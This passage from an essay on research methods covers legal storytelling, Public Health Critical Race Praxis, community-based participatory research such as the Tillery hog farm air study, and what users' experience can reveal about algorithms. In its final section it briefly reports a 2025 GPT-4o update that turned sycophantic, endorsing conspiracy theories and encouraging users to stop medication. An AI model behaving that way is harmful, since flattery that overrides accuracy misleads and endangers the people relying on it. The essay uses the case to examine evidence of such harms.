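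The leaflet describes a mechanism that works even if nobody on the committee is prejudiced. An auditor who examined only the September criteria would find nothing wrong with them. But Delgado made up the school, the candidate and the leaflet, so his essay can't show that any law school hires this way. It does offer a hypothesis that a researcher could test with hiring records. If the leaflet is right, people hired late in the season should have weaker formal credentials than people hired early, and more often have a friend on the faculty. Some rejected minority candidates should also have credentials as good as those of the late hires.

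Delgado admits that Henry exaggerates. Henry implies that many of the professors asked about his grades, when only two did. Delgado can correct him because Delgado invented the interview, but readers of a true story can rarely make such corrections.

### Whether stories are evidence

In *Telling Stories Out of School* (1993), Sherry and Farber agreed that stories can contribute a good deal to understanding the law and that stories "from the bottom" may have special benefits, but they asked how readers should judge a story's validity. A story may be false, and even a true one may be unrepresentative. This matters a lot in legal scholarship because a law based on one vivid case will also apply to thousands of people whose cases are different.

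Randall Kennedy, a Black law professor at Harvard, had raised a related objection in 1989. Delgado and others had argued that white scholars dominated writing on civil rights and neglected the work of minority scholars. Kennedy replied that a scholar's race does not make an argument valid, and that readers have to assess the work itself. He was right about arguments, such as those about employment law, but a report of what happened in an interview has to come from someone who was there.

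Delgado's main defence of storytelling is that the dominant group tells stories too. The professor in his example offers no evidence that qualified Black candidates are scarce, but only Henry has to prove his claims. Other defenders added that people judge new accounts by the standards of familiar ones, so an unfamiliar account tends to sound extreme even when accurate. They have identified a real double standard, but the remedy is to check both stories, as Sherry and Farber wanted.

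Some defenders went further and relied on social constructionism, the view that communities create much of what they call reality. Farber and Sherry, in *The 200,000 Cards of Dimitri Yurasov* (1994), objected that this would blur the line between scholarship and politics. Delgado had written that an event has no single true description, but his case doesn't depend on that claim. He contradicts the comfortable story of steady racial progress by mentioning that Black infants were dying at nearly twice the rate of white infants, a figure that helps him only if it is true for everybody.

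### The four stages of Public Health Critical Race Praxis

Public health researchers rely on measurement, so they could not simply borrow a method based on stories. Ford and Airhihenbuwa (2010), in *The public health critical race methodology*, adapted the theory for them. The word "praxis" refers to a cycle in which research, experience and practical action inform one another. Before starting, researchers ask how race may have shaped the aims of the study, including through its funding, and how they themselves are related to the people they are studying. They then work through four stages, or "focuses", each with its own principles. Ford and Airhihenbuwa (2018), in *Just What is Critical Race Theory*, set them out as follows:

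| Focus | What the researchers do | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary race relations | Work out how racism operates in the time and place they are studying | Primacy of racism; race as a social construct; ordinariness of racism; structural determinism |
| Knowledge production | Look for racial bias in what their field already believes | Social construction of knowledge; critical approaches; voice |
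| Conceptualization and measurement | Decide how to define and measure racism and the health outcome | Race as a social construct; intersectionality |
| Action | Use the findings to change conditions, and share them with the communities concerned | Critical approaches; disciplinary self-critique; intersectionality; voice |

Structural determinism is the tendency of institutions to preserve the existing distribution of power. Intersectionality means that forms of oppression such as racism and sexism interact, so researchers can't understand them by studying each alone and adding up the results. Voice means prioritising what marginalised people say. The principle of race consciousness, which is explicit attention to how race and racism work, applies throughout.

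This list has ten principles, as does the original 2010 paper, but later papers sometimes list eleven. *Public health critical race praxis at the intersection of traffic stops* (Fliss, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2022) includes gender as a social construct. It takes its list from a 2016 paper by Keon Gilbert and Rashawn Ray on police killings of Black men.

Ford and Airhihenbuwa also ask researchers to practise "centering in the margins", which means starting from the perspective of a marginalised group instead of the majority's. Smith, Redmond and colleagues (2023), in *Creating an Agenda for Black Birth Equity*, did this by analysing what five Black panellists said about childbirth in the United States. One man recalled that his wife's doctor dismissed her when she said she had a headache and felt unwell. The panel also heard that hospitals treat headaches in women who have recently given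 birth but overlook blood pressure above 160/110, and that reviews of maternal deaths had found such cases. Finding out whether the husband's account is part of a pattern takes reviewers who can read many patients' records, since he could report only what happened to his wife.

### From race to racism

Epidemiologists often put race into a statistical model as a risk factor, alongside age or income. If Black patients have worse health, this approach attributes the difference to being Black without explaining why. Ford and Airhihenbuwa instead describe race as a marker of risk that identifies people likely to be exposed to racism. They argue that researchers should then measure that exposure.

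Ford and colleagues had tried this in a study of HIV testing between 2003 and 2005. In preliminary research, some African Americans had said that discriminatory treatment by clinic staff might put people off being tested. The researchers recruited about 400 African Americans who had come to a public clinic about sexually transmitted diseases, where staff automatically offered everyone an HIV test. The standard model of health care use includes race as a characteristic that makes patients more or less likely to use care. The team replaced race with two measures of racism: how much everyday racism each patient perceived and how segregated their neighbourhood was. They then compared these measures with clinic records of who had taken the test, allowing for other influences such as how likely patients thought they were to have HIV.

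In 2009 the team published results that contradicted the hypothesis. Patients who perceived more racism were more likely to take the test. The question came from experience, and researchers doing a conventional study might not have asked it, though few people would have predicted the answer from that experience. But the sample included only people who had already come to the clinic, so the study could not detect anyone whom racism had kept away. Because all the patients were African American, it also could not show how much of any gap between Black and white patients was due to racism.

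The study also shows that the method need not make its conclusions inevitable. Under the principle of primacy, researchers assume from the start that racism is a major force in society, but here they turned that general assumption into a specific prediction that could have proved false.

Fliss and colleagues apply the same shift to traffic stops in a commentary that reports no new data. In the conventional view, they write, racial disparities in stops come from the behaviour of individual drivers and officers. The usual remedies are to identify openly racist officers, teach drivers how to behave when police stop them, or hold "meet-a-cop" events. Using the praxis, they also ask who decides where the police patrol and why the police make so many stops. If a department sends most of its patrols to Black neighbourhoods, its officers will stop more Black drivers even if each officer treats everyone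 alike. This explanation is plausible, but Fliss and colleagues don't measure how much of the disparity it accounts for. Researchers could estimate this by comparing stops before and after a city changes its patrol priorities.

In *Defining what's at stake*, Judson and Sharif (2025) apply all four focuses to police violence. They argue that most health research treats a police killing as a single event and measures what follows, which misses the harm that spreads through families and across generations. They present four cases of Black women and girls killed by police, drawn from an earlier study of 573 such deaths. For one case, Judson interviewed the victim's mother and sister. The cases suggest harms that larger studies could measure, but they are poor evidence of how common those harms are because the researchers chose recent cases with more news coverage.

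The shift also matters for algorithms, because separate error rates for Black and white users show a gap but don't explain it. In the health-care algorithm, the gap came from the choice to predict costs.

### How far the traditions overlap

Critical race theory has much in common with standpoint epistemology. Ford and Airhihenbuwa describe critical race theorists as "outsiders within" their disciplines, much like Wylie's insider-outsiders, and they expect people to reflect on their experience before it counts as knowledge. But standpoint theorists ask which social locations help with which questions, and the answer may have nothing to do with race. Critical race theorists begin with race and the law, and take it as established that racism is widespread. They also tie research to action, which is the fourth stage of Ford and Airhihenbuwa's praxis. This gives researchers a reason to produce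 something communities can use, but it can also give them a stake in a particular result. Self-critique helps guard against that bias, but testing their claims against data that could prove them wrong helps more.

Participatory methods in public health and critical race theory appear to have developed separately, although Hanna and colleagues wrote that the methods are grounded in the theory. A handbook of community-based participatory research had reached its second edition by 2008, two years before Ford and Airhihenbuwa formally introduced critical race theory to public health. In their 2018 paper, Ford and Airhihenbuwa acknowledge that health workers had been organising communities and building clinics to fight racism for decades without the theory. They also count a well-known allegory about racism, which the physician Camara Jones published in 2000, as counter-storytelling that did not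 draw on critical race theory.

In *Public Health Critical Race Praxis* (2016), Ford describes some friction between the two traditions. Some researchers, practitioners and community organisations consider critical race theory so academic that it excludes people, which they think contradicts the participatory approach. Ford takes the criticism seriously and credits CBPR, which influenced the praxis on at least this point, with teaching researchers to question their own privilege.

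Other researchers have since combined the two. Petteway and González (2022), in *Engaging Public Health Critical Race Praxis in Local Social Determinants of Health*, describe a programme in Portland, Oregon, that trained 14 young people from an after-school scheme as researchers. The young people photographed and mapped places that they thought affected their health, then analysed the photographs themselves. Petteway and González list critical race theory and CBPR as separate sources for the programme, and use the praxis to explain why the young people's knowledge should count.

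Researchers can follow the praxis without giving a community any control. Ford and Airhihenbuwa ask them to benefit communities directly "to the extent possible", for example by sharing the findings, but academics may still choose the question and run the study. Ford worries that minority academics could become stand-ins for the people they study. She points out that the HIV epidemic has advanced many scientific careers, including her own, while the racial disparities have persisted.

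## How community-based participatory research works

Community-based participatory research (CBPR) requires academics, at least in principle, to make decisions jointly with community members, which Public Health Critical Race Praxis does not. Some CBPR teams have also compared residents' reports with measurements, and claims about what different groups know need this kind of check.

### Two origins

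The psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed "action research" in 1946. He wanted social scientists to work on practical problems, such as hostility between ethnic groups, by repeatedly planning a step, taking it, and using what happened to plan the next one. Lewin thought people were more likely to change their behaviour if they had helped to gather the facts. But his method did not require anyone to give up power, and a factory's managers could use it just to make the factory run better.

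A more radical tradition grew up in Latin America. The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire taught poor adults to read by discussing their living conditions with them, and he argued that they should investigate those conditions instead of receiving an expert's account. In the 1970s the Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals-Borda worked with peasants who were campaigning for land. He became a leading advocate of participatory action research, in which people study their own situation together with academics to change it. *Achieving the Health Equity Agenda Through Transformative Community-Engaged Strategies* (Gilbert, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) traces part of CBPR to Freire's idea of critical consciousness, which people develop by alternating between reflection and action. Critical consciousness is close to what standpoint theorists call a standpoint.

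### The definition and the eight principles

Israel, Schulz and colleagues (1998), in *Review of Community-Based Research*, define community-based research and list principles that health researchers still draw on. They describe a collaboration that "equitably involves" community members, representatives of organisations and researchers in all aspects of the research, and that uses the results to improve the community's health. Many studies that take place in a community don't meet this definition because the residents have no influence over them.

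The eight principles are:

1. Work with a community that its members identify with, such as a neighbourhood or a scattered ethnic group. A city may be too loose a collection of people to qualify.
2. Build on what the community already has, including people's skills, their networks and institutions such as churches.
3. Share control over every phase of the research.
4. Combine research with action, so that all the partners benefit.
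5. Learn from one another, and pay attention to inequalities between the partners and within the community.
6. Work in cycles, returning to earlier steps as the partners learn more.
7. Treat health as well-being and not just the absence of disease, and consider its social and economic causes as well as its biological ones.
8. Give the findings to all the partners in language they can understand, and consult participants before publishing.

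Israel and colleagues present these as goals that a project can meet to varying degrees. They also doubt that sharing every task is always worthwhile. For instance, teaching residents to run statistical analyses may leave them less time to interpret the results.

The first principle is hard to apply in research on algorithms. Unlike tenants on one street, the patients whom a hospital's software ranks too low may never have met and may not know that they have anything in common.

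### The view of science behind it

Israel and colleagues contrast CBPR with positivism, which they describe as the dominant view in public health. On this view, a single reality exists independently of the investigator, who can study it from a distance without letting values intrude. They think positivism has led researchers to rank scientific knowledge above knowledge from experience and to separate research from practice.

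They draw instead on critical theory and constructivism. According to critical theory, there is a reality, but politics, culture, race and gender have shaped it over time, and researchers' values affect what they find. Constructivists hold much the same view of reality as the social constructionists who defended legal storytelling, and add that findings can't be separated from the relationship between researcher and participants.

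CBPR can work without constructivism, just as Delgado's storytelling could. A community that wants to prove a factory is polluting its air needs the pollution to be real for the factory's owners too. Israel and colleagues also leave the choice of methods open, so CBPR teams can use statistics as well as interviews.

### Who decides at each stage

The table follows a project from start to finish and compares the ideal with what usually happens in a conventional study.

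| Stage | CBPR | Conventional study |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | The partners agree on how to make decisions and divide the money, sometimes in a written memorandum | Academics form a team and consult others if they need to |
| Question | The partners choose it together, starting from the community's concerns | Academics choose it, often to fill a gap in the literature |
| Design | Academics explain the options, and community members help choose what to measure and how | Academics choose the methods |
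| Data | Community members help to recruit people, conduct interviews or take measurements | Research staff collect data from participants |
| Analysis | Academics often run the statistics, and all the partners discuss what the results mean | Academics do both |
| Release | Community members see the results and comment on them before publication | Academics publish in a journal, and participants may never hear the results |
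| Action | The partners use the results to seek changes, then decide what to study next | Academics make recommendations and leave the rest to others |

In practice, projects often don't involve the community at every stage. *Community-Based Participatory Research* (Viswanathan, Ammerman and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 60 studies from the United States and Canada for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. In 50 of them, community members helped recruit participants or keep them in the study. Community members helped set priorities and form hypotheses in 28, though some of those researchers mainly wanted them to confirm existing priorities. Nineteen studies shared funding with the community. Only 14 mentioned community involvement in writing the proposal, and researchers often applied for grants before the community had any part in the project. Few articles mentioned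 community partners helping interpret the data or write the paper.

Communities had the most influence over finding participants and the least over the beginning and end of the research, partly because of money. Funders want a detailed plan before they pay, but partners who will choose the research question together cannot write one in advance. Israel and colleagues add that when a university holds the grant, it can be so slow to reimburse community groups that they feel disrespected. Building trust also takes time, especially where earlier researchers took data and never came back with results. The partners may disagree about how to spend that time. In some projects, the academics wanted to make sure everybody had a say, while the community members wanted to get on with the work.

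### Three neighbouring approaches

CBPR requires researchers to share control of the research with the community. People often use the term interchangeably with "community engagement", which is broader. Haroz, Goklish and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Health Disparities through Community Engagement in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Prevention Science*, describe community engagement as a range from outreach through consultation, involvement and collaboration to shared leadership. A hospital that only asks patients to comment on a leaflet is engaging with them but isn't doing CBPR.

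In citizen science, members of the public collect or sort data, often to answer a question scientists have chosen. For example, birdwatchers send in their counts. Their project would become CBPR only if they also helped decide what to count and what to do with the results.

Participatory design gives the users of a product a part in designing it. Scandinavian researchers and trade unions developed it in the 1970s as computers entered workplaces. It produces a product, whereas CBPR produces findings. The users also may not be the people the product affects most. A welfare office that asks its caseworkers to help design a program that scores claimants is practising participatory design, even if no claimant takes part.

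### The hog farms of eastern North Carolina

In the early 1990s, several industrial hog operations opened in Tillery, a mostly African American rural community in North Carolina. These farms keep the animals in large barns, store their waste in open pits and spray it on fields. *Integrating Epidemiology, Education, and Organizing for Environmental Justice* (Wing, Horton and colleagues, 2008) recounts that neighbours petitioned officials about the smell. The officials replied that the farms' permits already required them to protect the environment, and asked for research that documented a problem. Some residents had reported strong odours to air quality inspectors, but the smell had faded by the time the inspectors arrived.

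Concerned Citizens of Tillery, a local organisation founded in 1978, therefore joined with the epidemiologist Steve Wing and his colleagues at the University of North Carolina. Residents had many fears, from a spoiled quality of life to cancer. The team decided to study only the short-term effects of air pollution, partly because residents complained mainly about odours that came and went. The study followed each person for two weeks, which is too short to detect cancer, so that fear remained untested.

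**The design.** Epidemiologists usually compare people who live near a source of pollution with people who do not. But the two groups may also differ in diet, work or medical history. Wing's team instead compared each person with herself at different times. For symptoms, they used a model of this form:

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{it}=1)}{P(Y_{it}=0)} = \alpha_i + \beta x_{it} + \gamma m_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}=1$ if person $i$ reports a symptom at session $t$, $x_{it}$ is the pollution at the time, $m_{it}$ records whether it is morning or evening, and $\alpha_i$ is the person's baseline. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how the odds of a symptom change with pollution. Someone who is often ill, or who complains a lot, has a high baseline, but this doesn't affect $\beta$. The model can't correct for a person who reports more symptoms because she has just smelled hogs.

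Between 2003 and 2005, 102 non-smoking adults from 16 communities who lived within 1.5 miles of a hog operation volunteered. One had trouble following the procedure, so the analyses cover 101. Twice a day for about two weeks, the volunteers sat outside for ten minutes and rated the smell of hogs from 0 to 8. They then recorded their symptoms and mood in a diary, took their blood pressure, blew into a lung monitor and collected a saliva sample. Meanwhile, instruments on a trailer in the neighbourhood measured airborne particles and hydrogen sulfide, a gas that rotting hog waste gives off.

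Besides keeping the diaries, residents helped design the study and recruit participants. The team interviewed 26 people beforehand to work out the questions and their wording, and the organisation's research advisory board approved the procedure. Local organisers did most of the recruiting, which academics could hardly have done alone in a region where the pork industry is a major employer. One man who lived close to the spray fields said he was worried about his children but could not take part because he might lose his job.

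*Air Pollution and Odor in Communities Near Industrial Swine Operations* (Wing, Horton and colleagues, 2008) reports 1,655 episodes of outdoor odour. In nine of the 16 neighbourhoods, participants smelled hogs on more than half the days. Their odour ratings rose by an average of 0.15 points for each additional part per billion of hydrogen sulfide. Twelve participants had been checking the monitors and could have seen the readings, but excluding them did not change the result. The researchers also tested everyone's sense of smell and found no such relationship among the few people whose sense of smell was poor, as one would expect if the ratings reflected something in the air.

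Outsiders' ratings of the smell were also close to the residents'. In *Symptomatic Effects of Exposure to Diluted Air*, Schiffman, Studwell and colleagues (2005) had 48 healthy volunteers breathe diluted air from a hog house for an hour in a laboratory, and clean air in another session. At 24 ppb of hydrogen sulfide, the volunteers rated the smell at 5.29 on average. A simple regression on the residents' ratings predicts 5.33 at that concentration. The close match is partly luck, since the neighbourhood monitors rarely recorded so much gas, but the comparison doesn't suggest that the residents were exaggerating.

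Schinasi, Horton and colleagues (2011), in *Air Pollution, Lung Function, and Physical Symptoms*, found that each extra point in reported odour raised the odds of eye irritation by about 70%. This is weak evidence by itself, because the same person reported both the smell and the symptom. Hydrogen sulfide levels provide a better test. Each extra ppb raised the odds of eye irritation by about 16% and the odds of difficulty breathing over the previous 12 hours by about 39%.

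Many other results were negative. Schinasi and colleagues found little connection between the pollutants and stomach problems, headaches or dizziness, and only fine particles were clearly related to lung function. They examined more than 160 combinations of pollutant and outcome, so a few would look related by chance. But seven of the 26 combinations involving hydrogen sulfide were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce only one or two. All seven concerned the eyes, the nose or breathing. The laboratory volunteers also reported more eye irritation in hog air than in clean air. Unlike the residents, they reported more headaches and nausea too. The objective measurements of their health did not change.

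People can exaggerate a cough in a diary much more easily than a reading on a blood pressure monitor. In *Air Pollution from Industrial Swine Operations and Blood Pressure of Neighboring Residents*, Wing, Horton and Rose (2012) estimated that diastolic pressure, the lower of the two numbers, was almost 2 mmHg higher when the odour was very strong than when there was none. Systolic pressure, the upper number, was almost 3 mmHg higher at 10 ppb of hydrogen sulfide than at zero. These changes are small and temporary, and close to nine in ten of the hourly gas readings were too low for the instrument to detect. Wing and colleagues think that repeated increases might contribute to chronic high blood pressure, but their study could not test this.

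The study is good evidence that the odours were real and disrupted people's lives. On 118 occasions, participants changed or cancelled an activity, such as a barbecue or hanging out the washing, because of the smell. The study is a poor guide to how common the problem was across the region, because the organisers looked for neighbourhoods where people had already complained. It may also have understated the problem. In several neighbourhoods, participants said that farms had stopped or moved their spraying while the trailer was there, and in some cases had started again as soon as it left. The academics would have had no reason to suspect this without the residents, although they could not rule out ordinary variation in the odour as the explanation.

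The residents could not have established the link to hydrogen sulfide without the instruments. The team had no equipment to measure other pollutants, including ammonia. *Satellite Observations of Atmospheric Ammonia Inequalities Associated with Industrialized Swine Facilities* (2025) fills part of that gap with measurements from space, collected without the involvement of the industry or local government.

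**Release and action.** Soon after finishing in each community, the team returned with a preliminary report on the local air, and the discussion often turned to what residents could do about it. Two organisers from Concerned Citizens of Tillery co-wrote the paper on the study's methods, but nobody from the organisation co-wrote the three papers that report the measurements.

The researchers also had to protect the participants. After an earlier study, the university had made them give records, with the names removed, to lawyers for the pork industry. This time they obtained a federal certificate that helps researchers withhold participants' identities, even from a court. Robert Alvarez reports in *New Research Vindicates Scientist Attacked by Pork Industry Over Environmental Racism Charges* that by 2019, lawsuits against a subsidiary of the pork producer Smithfield had won dozens of residents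 millions of dollars. Alvarez, who admires Wing, credits the research with helping the residents, but he doesn't explain how much it affected the verdicts.

### Effects on research quality and health

Viswanathan and colleagues looked for evidence that CBPR achieves its aims and found many descriptions of partnerships but few tests. Of the 60 studies they reviewed, 30 included an intervention, such as a campaign to increase cancer screening. Only 12 of those had completed and evaluated the intervention, and four of the 12 were randomised controlled trials.

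The reviewers scored the 12 studies from 1 to 3 for research quality and for the quality of community participation, and the averages were 2.3 and 2.2 respectively. They saw little sign that more participation meant worse research, previously a common worry among people who review grant proposals. In 11 of the studies, the researchers reported that community involvement had improved the intervention, and in eight they reported that it had helped with recruitment, but they were judging their own projects. The reviewers also warned that participation can introduce bias if community partners recruit unusually motivated people or object to assigning people to groups at random.

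The effects on health are even less certain. Two of the 12 studies measured physical health, three measured cancer screening and four measured other behaviour, such as drinking or safer sex. The remaining three dealt with outcomes such as emotional support. The reviewers could not combine such different results. The stronger or more consistent improvements they saw generally came from the studies with better research designs. Among all 60 studies, three reported a clear change in public policy, and five reported changes in private institutions or at a local level.

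Even a good trial may not isolate the effect of participation. If a community helps to design a screening programme, and women who are offered it get screened more often than women who are not, the programme works. But academics working alone might have designed one that worked just as well. Researchers would have to compare the two programmes to find out, and Viswanathan and colleagues found no basis for comparing CBPR with conventional research in this way. They also found no data on cost-effectiveness, which matters because CBPR takes so much time for everyone involved.

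Supporters still disagree about how much CBPR has achieved. Haroz and colleagues, citing later work, describe it as effective in reducing health inequities and repeat a description of it as the "gold standard" for prevention research that advances health equity. Gilbert and colleagues are less satisfied, noting that public health adopted CBPR about three decades ago and that large gaps in life expectancy and infant mortality have persisted or grown. They think most of its successes have involved individual behaviour or better communication between patients and doctors, and that CBPR could become an industry that studies inequality without changing its causes. The persistence of these gaps suggests that equal partnerships between universities and community groups are not enough to close them, though it doesn't prove that CBPR failed, because nobody knows how large the gaps would be without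 it.

### Adoption in health AI

Very few researchers who build AI for health care have worked this way. Loftus, Balch and colleagues (2024), in *Community-engaged artificial intelligence research*, searched three medical databases for articles published up to January 2023. Of roughly 10,880 articles on AI applications in health care, 21 (0.2%) described community involvement.

Even that figure overstates the amount of CBPR. Loftus and colleagues used "community" to mean any setting outside an academic hospital, and counted a project as engaged if its data came from such a setting. One of the 21 projects analysed 158,714 Twitter posts by US state health insurance agencies and the companies that manage care for them. Only one project involved people from the community in designing its application, a program that searches medical records for signs of child abuse. Those people were local paediatricians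 and child protection officials, so the review gives no example of patients or families helping with design. However, the search covered only medical databases and required particular words in the title or abstract, so it probably missed some projects.

Haroz and colleagues describe a more recent project, much closer to CBPR, to develop a tool for identifying people at high risk of suicide in a Native American community. Elsewhere, a large health system's suicide model had performed far worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients than for other groups. In 2017, tribal partners asked their longtime collaborators at Johns Hopkins University to help them develop their own tool. A tribal resolution authorised the analysis of ten years of local records, and the tribe reviews and approves papers before publication.

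The resulting model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.87. This means that 87% of the time, it gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to attempt suicide than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and the existing practice of treating anyone with a past attempt as high-risk had an AUC of 0.57.

Community partners also influenced how the tool works. The case managers who would use it wanted fewer false alarms, even if the model then missed more people at risk, because they expected to identify some of those people themselves. No formula could have settled this choice, so it made sense to ask people who knew the work. But the people at risk, who bear the harm when they are missed, might have chosen differently.

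Haroz and colleagues report that, in a later study of 400 people, the tool helped staff reach more of those at highest risk and reduced suicidal behaviour among them. The results are encouraging, but they come from the team that developed the tool. They also don't show what the tribe's participation added to the model's accuracy, because nobody built a second model from the same records without that participation. The tribe's clearest contribution came earlier, when tribal partners asked for a tool and gave permission to use the data.

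Other projects give people less control. In Colorado, Haroz and colleagues interviewed 18 clients of local health programmes about adapting existing chatbots for Latino patients. The clients wanted Spanish, less typing and the name of a health care organisation they could trust. For *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* (2026), Remfry, Reynolds and colleagues worked with 22 residents of a poor London borough who had several long-term illnesses. Six of them spoke no English, and none had advised researchers before. In six workshops, the residents used collage, clay, drawings of the body and an AI image generator to describe their health and care.

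The residents raised points that a data scientist could easily overlook, such as how a lack of routine appointments affects people with several illnesses, and the value of including local housing data in a model. At the last workshop, the researchers presented a paper tree whose leaves showed the priorities they had gathered, and the residents could add, change or remove them. However, the workshops were part of a larger academic study, and the decision to apply machine learning to health records had already been made. The residents could influence what the researchers looked for, but the tree did not include the question of whether to build such models at all.

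## What lived experience can and cannot show about an algorithm

A complaint about an algorithm usually contains several claims, and experience supports some of them much better than others. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained online that it had become sycophantic. Some reported answers that supported conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) say in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the company failed to spot the problem in advance partly because it is hard to anticipate all the ways people use such a product.

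### Six claims

A user might write that she stopped taking her medication on ChatGPT's advice, that she became ill, and that the update was to blame. Her post would bear on six different claims.

| Claim | How strong her testimony is | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| A harm exists | Strong, if she could observe it | A record, such as the saved conversation |
| What it consists of | Very strong | Accounts from people in other circumstances |
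| How bad it is | Strong on what it cost her, weaker on how it compares with other harms | Medical records, bills, a common scale |
| By what path it arises | Strong on the steps she went through, weak on what happened inside the company | Documents, code, interviews with staff |
| How common it is | Very weak | A random sample or complete records |
| Whether the algorithm caused it | Weak | A comparison in which only the algorithm changes |

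A person harmed by an algorithm is the best source on what the harm consists of, especially if part of it is how something feels, an exception that even Dror allows. She is less reliable on how bad the harm is, because people get used to poor treatment and may stop mentioning it.

Social media posts are a poor guide to how common a problem is. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that people share what is funny or inflammatory, and that some users had deliberately provoked the sycophantic answers they posted. They also describe an analysis of Reddit, where posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to grow substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Without OpenAI's usage data, the posts can't show how many people used ChatGPT this way or whether the new model caused the increase.

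Users noticed the sycophancy just after the update, and OpenAI could fix it by withdrawing the update, so the evidence that the update caused it was unusually good. The evidence was much weaker for the severe mental health crises, involving "spiritual delusions", that people described on Reddit at about the same time. Many of these had been going on for weeks, so the update could not fully explain them. A relative can describe how someone changed, but can't know whether he would have become ill without the software.

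### Sixteen interviews

Interview studies are usually small. Suppose researchers interview $n$ people from a population in which a proportion $p$ have suffered some harm. The chance that they include at least one affected person is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a harm affects 1% of all users and researchers choose 16 users at random, they have about a 15% chance of including anyone affected. They would need about 460 users to raise that chance to 99%. But if the harm affects 30% of a particular group, choosing 16 people from that group gives them a chance of over 99%. This is the best statistical argument for starting with an affected community, and it does not assume that the community has special insight.

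The same 16 people are a poor basis for estimating a rate. Suppose five of them describe the harm. If the researchers assumed that the same share of all users had suffered it, they would overstate the true rate of 1% about thirtyfold. Their estimate for the group itself would also be rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 59%.

The formula assumes that the interviews are independent, meaning that the next person is equally likely to have suffered the harm whether or not the last one did. Researchers often break this assumption by asking participants to bring friends. If the 16 people came from four families, and the harm always affected a whole family or none of it, the interviews would be equivalent to four independent ones. The chance of finding the harm would fall from over 99% to 76%.

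It also assumes that people notice the harm and mention it. If only a proportion $q$ of those affected do so, $pq$ replaces $p$. In the group where the harm affects 30%, the chance of hearing about it drops to 39% if one in ten affected people would mention it, and to zero if none would, however many interviews are held.

### An advert that never appears

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) cites research which found that women were less likely than men to see online adverts for highly paid jobs. A woman who isn't shown these adverts has nothing to report, because other adverts take their place and her screen looks normal. She could compare her adverts with a male colleague's, but any difference might come from their ages or search histories. An auditor can test for the effect of gender by creating many accounts that differ only in stated gender and counting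 the adverts for highly paid jobs that each receives. Women who are looking for work might still help the auditor decide which kinds of job to check.

### The score that patients never saw

The health-care algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost was at least as hard for patients to detect. Unlike most outside auditors, Obermeyer and colleagues could see the algorithm's inputs and scores, what it was predicting, and the patients' later health. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its extra-care programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

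The researchers compared patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked the scores only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would also have passed conventional validity tests.

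The bias came from a gap between how ill patients were and how much care they received. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that problems with transport, work or childcare may have kept poorer patients from getting care, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors may also have reduced the care Black patients received.

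To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real replacement algorithm would probably raise it less, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance. The researchers also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the algorithm that predicted total costs and 26.7% under the one that predicted active chronic conditions.

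Doctors met these patients and could have corrected the ranking, but they barely did. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. If the doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The company and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

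Patients could hardly have seen any of this in their own care, but they might have helped before anyone built the algorithm. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and want auditors to ask who chose a system's target and why it should represent the underlying goal. A patient who learned that the hospital would rank people by cost might have objected that her costs were low because she couldn't get to appointments. But the developers did not need her to warn them, since researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs.

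Statistical tools can now find this kind of error with much less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least biased target using 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available. But somebody had to supply the targets for it to compare, such as active chronic conditions and avoidable costs. Lived experience can suggest targets to test, even if it can't show which one is best.

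### Refusals wrongly blamed on software

People can also blame an algorithm for a decision that a person made. Suppose a bank's software approves a loan, but an employee then refuses it because a document is missing. The bank's letter gives no reason, and the applicant, who has read about biased algorithms, assumes that an algorithm rejected her. She is right that the bank refused her, but its decision log could show that the software was not the cause.

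Collecting more complaints doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because many people can make the same mistake. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out what reports can establish about a group. Suppose that a group makes up 10% of a bank's applicants but files 15% of the complaints, so that it complains at $m = 1.5$ times the average rate. Let $t$ be the rate at which members who have suffered the harm complain, and $f$ the rate at which the other members complain, both as multiples of the same average. The proportion of the group that has suffered the harm is then

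$$\frac{m-f}{t-f}.$$

If $t=2$, half the group has suffered discrimination when $f=1$, and nobody has when $f=1.5$. The complaints are identical in both cases, and neither $t$ nor $f$ can be worked out from them. People whom banks have treated badly may be quicker to suspect discrimination, which would raise $f$, or may have given up complaining, which would lower $t$.

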